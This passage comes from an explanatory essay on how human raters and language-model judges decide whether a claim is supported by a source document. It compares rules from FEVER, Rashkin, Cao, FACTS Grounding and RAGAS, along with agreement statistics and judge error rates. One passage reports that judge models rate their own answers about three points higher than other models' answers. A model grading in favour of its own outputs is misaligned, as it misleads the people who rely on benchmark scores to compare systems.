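| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 68% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 16% |
| Unsupported and false | 421 | 15% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 2% |

Cao and colleagues found that just over half of the additions were true. In one summary, the program had turned "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". They tested a newer program than Maynez and colleagues did, and they also judged each item separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if everything in it was. A summary with one true addition and one false one therefore counts as false in the earlier study, and as one true and one false addition in the later one.

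### Knowledge that is "truly trivial"

Language models now do much of this grading. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to answer only from it. Other models then judge the answers. One prompt asks the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or, for sentences such as greetings and opinions, not in need of a source. For each sentence labelled supported, the judge must quote an excerpt from the document that fully entails it, and the judge "should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial".

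The inference that Lyon is in France is probably trivial, but the same inference about Oyonnax, a small town north-east of Lyon, is probably not trivial to a reader in Ohio. A language model can recall both facts equally easily, so it has to estimate what other people find trivial rather than rely on its own recall.

Some graders have looser or stricter rules. A judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets a model use its own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it, unless the task implies that the answer must come from the context, as summarizing does. RAGAS, an automatic measure of faithfulness, is much stricter. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), it counts everything that the context doesn't state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on the figures supplied and the remark "I don't have that information".

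Few of these rules mention a case like the Lyon pair, so most of the verdicts below are what the rules seem to imply:

| Rules | Outside knowledge | "The firm is French" |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, by Thorne and colleagues | Only with a Wikipedia sentence to back it | Supported, with the sentence about Lyon on record |
| "According to" test, by Rashkin and colleagues | No assumptions beyond the text | Could go either way |
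| Maynez and colleagues | Acceptable if true | Passes |
| Cao and colleagues | Labelled separately as true or false | Supported, or unsupported but true |
| FACTS Grounding prompt, by Jacovi and colleagues | Only if "truly trivial" | Probably supported |
| RAGAS, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes it | None | Probably unsupported |

### Where human graders disagree

People apply these rules fairly consistently. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims and agreed with a kappa of 0.68. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, five trained raters judged each answer, summary or table description. Their agreement on attribution ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, and was lowest for summaries. Cao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.81 on 800 items. Their task was the easiest of the three, because whether an article contains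 a name is a narrower question than whether it supports a paragraph.

Agreement with experts was lower. Rashkin and colleagues had two members of their team rate 50 answers and 50 summaries and then settle their differences. The raters' alpha against these experts' joint verdict was 0.54 for the answers and 0.61 for the summaries. The raters tended to be more lenient than the experts, mostly over vague wording and names. One answer said that Ann Veneman received an award, but the source called the recipient only "she" and "veneman". Three of five raters marked the answer as unsupported because they couldn't be sure that it was the same person.

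FEVER had the same difficulty. An annotator could easily accept a sentence about David Beckham's debut for Manchester United as support for "David Beckham was with United", without noticing that they had assumed "United" meant Manchester United. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, only four had the wrong label. In most of the faulty examples, the label was right but the sentences the annotator had selected were not enough to justify it. This suggests that people often supply the missing step without noticing, and an instruction not to use world knowledge can't prevent that.

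Rashkin and colleagues concluded that raters inevitably draw on world knowledge. They had to set conventions for such cases, including whether a surname is enough to identify a person and whether a place name can stand alone if no other well-known place shares it. Such a convention settles which Lyon an article means, but not whether a rater may add that Lyon is in France.

### Language models as graders

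Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts on 402 answers that people had already labelled. Two of the prompts differ mainly in that one adds a paragraph telling the judge to be very strict and to use only trivial world knowledge. The other also asks for the closest passage when a sentence is unsupported, so a difference in their results may not come only from the added paragraph.

| Judge | Unsupported answers accepted: ordinary prompt | Unsupported answers accepted: strict prompt | Supported answers rejected: ordinary prompt | Supported answers rejected: strict prompt |
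|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 32% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 34% | 31% | 35% |

With the strict prompt, the models caught more unsupported answers but also rejected more good ones. Only about 50 or 60 of the answers were unsupported, so the percentages are rough, but the direction was the same for all three models. Even with the strict prompt, the judges accepted between a third and more than half of the answers that people had rejected. Jacovi and colleagues chose the strict prompt for the GPT and Gemini judges and a different one for Claude, which did better with that one.

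Scores on the benchmark therefore depend on the judge. On the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 71% of the answers by OpenAI's o1-mini fully grounded, and GPT-4o found 50%. The models rated their own answers about three points higher on average than those of other models, so the benchmark averages the scores of three judges to reduce favouritism. The average still combines three interpretations of "trivial".

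*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that uses newer judges and also scores other abilities, including recall of facts without a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on grounding (70% to 36%) but lower on recall (31% to 57%). In the same suite, the judge for questions about images marks an answer wrong if it contradicts common knowledge, so the knowledge that judges may use differs between parts of one benchmark.

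A grader's own knowledge can also make it reject claims that the source does support. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, an official answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate agreed with the official answer. They then replaced the official answer with a wrong one and adjusted the candidates to match. A model that follows the official answer should be equally accurate both times, and one that always gives the same verdict would score 50%.

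When the official answer to a science question was replaced with a randomly chosen wrong one, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether candidate answers matched it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but only from 99.0% to 85.2% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. In most of the errors, the judge rejected a candidate that matched the replacement. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question, so the judges could follow the instructions, and the conflict with their own knowledge caused the errors. The drop was larger when the replacement contained famous names.

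Lee and colleagues found that neither larger models nor more detailed instructions solved the problem, and they treat it as a fundamental limitation, though their figures for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen suggest that newer models have largely overcome it, at least when the official answer is a single short phrase. The study is only indirect evidence about support, because its judge compares two short answers and doesn't have to read a document. But the same error could occur with the Lyon article. A model that has learned that the firm is in Turin may mark "The firm is based in Lyon" as wrong, even though the article states this.

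*When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports a small pilot from November 2026 that compares graders on 20 answers its author had labelled by hand. The study's own model judge agreed with the author on 19. RAGAS agreed on 15, but marking every answer as unsupported would have scored the same, because RAGAS found something unsupported in all 20, including the five the author considered clean. When a stronger Claude model replaced the study's judge, it found many more added claims, and the comparison between the two models under test changed. Twenty answers are too few to rank graders, but the pilot shows that a newer judge can apply a stricter standard, finding faults that the earlier judge, or perhaps the author, would have let pass.

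### Strict, lenient and recorded

A grader can accept only what the source states or plainly entails, can add what any reader knows, or can add a fact on condition of writing it down. The table applies these three rules to four pairs:

| Source | Claim | Strict rule | Common-knowledge rule | Written-fact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is based in Lyon. | The firm is French. | Unsupported | Supported | Supported, given that Lyon is in France |
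| Mr Juncker addressed the European Parliament. | The President of the European Commission addressed the European Parliament. | Unsupported | Depends on the reader | Supported, given Juncker's office at the time |
| The subway opened in 1904. | The subway opened in late 1904. | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported, given that it opened on 27 October |
| The patient takes warfarin. | The patient has atrial fibrillation. | Unsupported | A doctor might accept it | Doubtful, because the fact on record would be that warfarin patients *often* have it |

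When the strict rule errs, it usually rejects a true and useful statement. Rashkin and colleagues found that only 54% of the understandable news summaries by journalists were fully attributable to their articles. One journalist had mentioned that Blackpool were bottom of their league, which the article didn't say but readers of the sports pages probably knew. A program that copied sentences scored 99%, so training a program to follow the rule would reward copying. The rule is easy to automate, though. Cao and colleagues found that a simple check of word overlap spotted unsupported names with 93% accuracy, as well as their own classifier did, but was much worse than the classifier at telling whether the names were false.

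The strict rule suits medical summaries because a plausible addition can do harm. Doctors often prescribe warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but they also prescribe it for blood clots and for patients with mechanical heart valves. A summary that infers atrial fibrillation from a warfarin prescription could mislead the next doctor. There is little evidence about how well graders would apply the rule to medical summaries. Jacovi and colleagues included medical documents but removed requests that needed expertise, and Rashkin and colleagues told raters to set aside sources that only an expert could judge.

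Allowing common knowledge suits general search, where people would find it absurd to flag "French" as an invention. It causes errors because graders have different background knowledge. One rater knows who Juncker is and another doesn't, while a language model can identify Juncker and locate Oyonnax. The rule also lets in false beliefs, because they feel like common knowledge to the people who hold them.

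Writing down the added fact suits fact checking, where a reader may want to see the reasoning. But the facts a grader can add need a limit. A grader who looks up the subway's opening date has verified "late 1904" without using the source. The PASCAL organisers' rule that a hypothesis must not follow from background knowledge alone excludes this, and a written record makes violations easy to see.

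Finding evidence for or against a claim is slow, and annotators miss some of it. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, and the annotators found 72% of the evidence that experts found with unlimited time.

If graders record the outside facts they rely on, one set of labels can serve several purposes. When a label reads "supported, given that Lyon is in France", a hospital can count the claim as unsupported and a search engine can accept it, without anyone grading the pair again. FACTS Grounding already asks its judges to explain each label, so a separate field for outside facts would be a small addition. The field would still miss facts that graders don't notice they are using. Most would write down that Lyon is in France, but few would add that a firm based in France counts as French.
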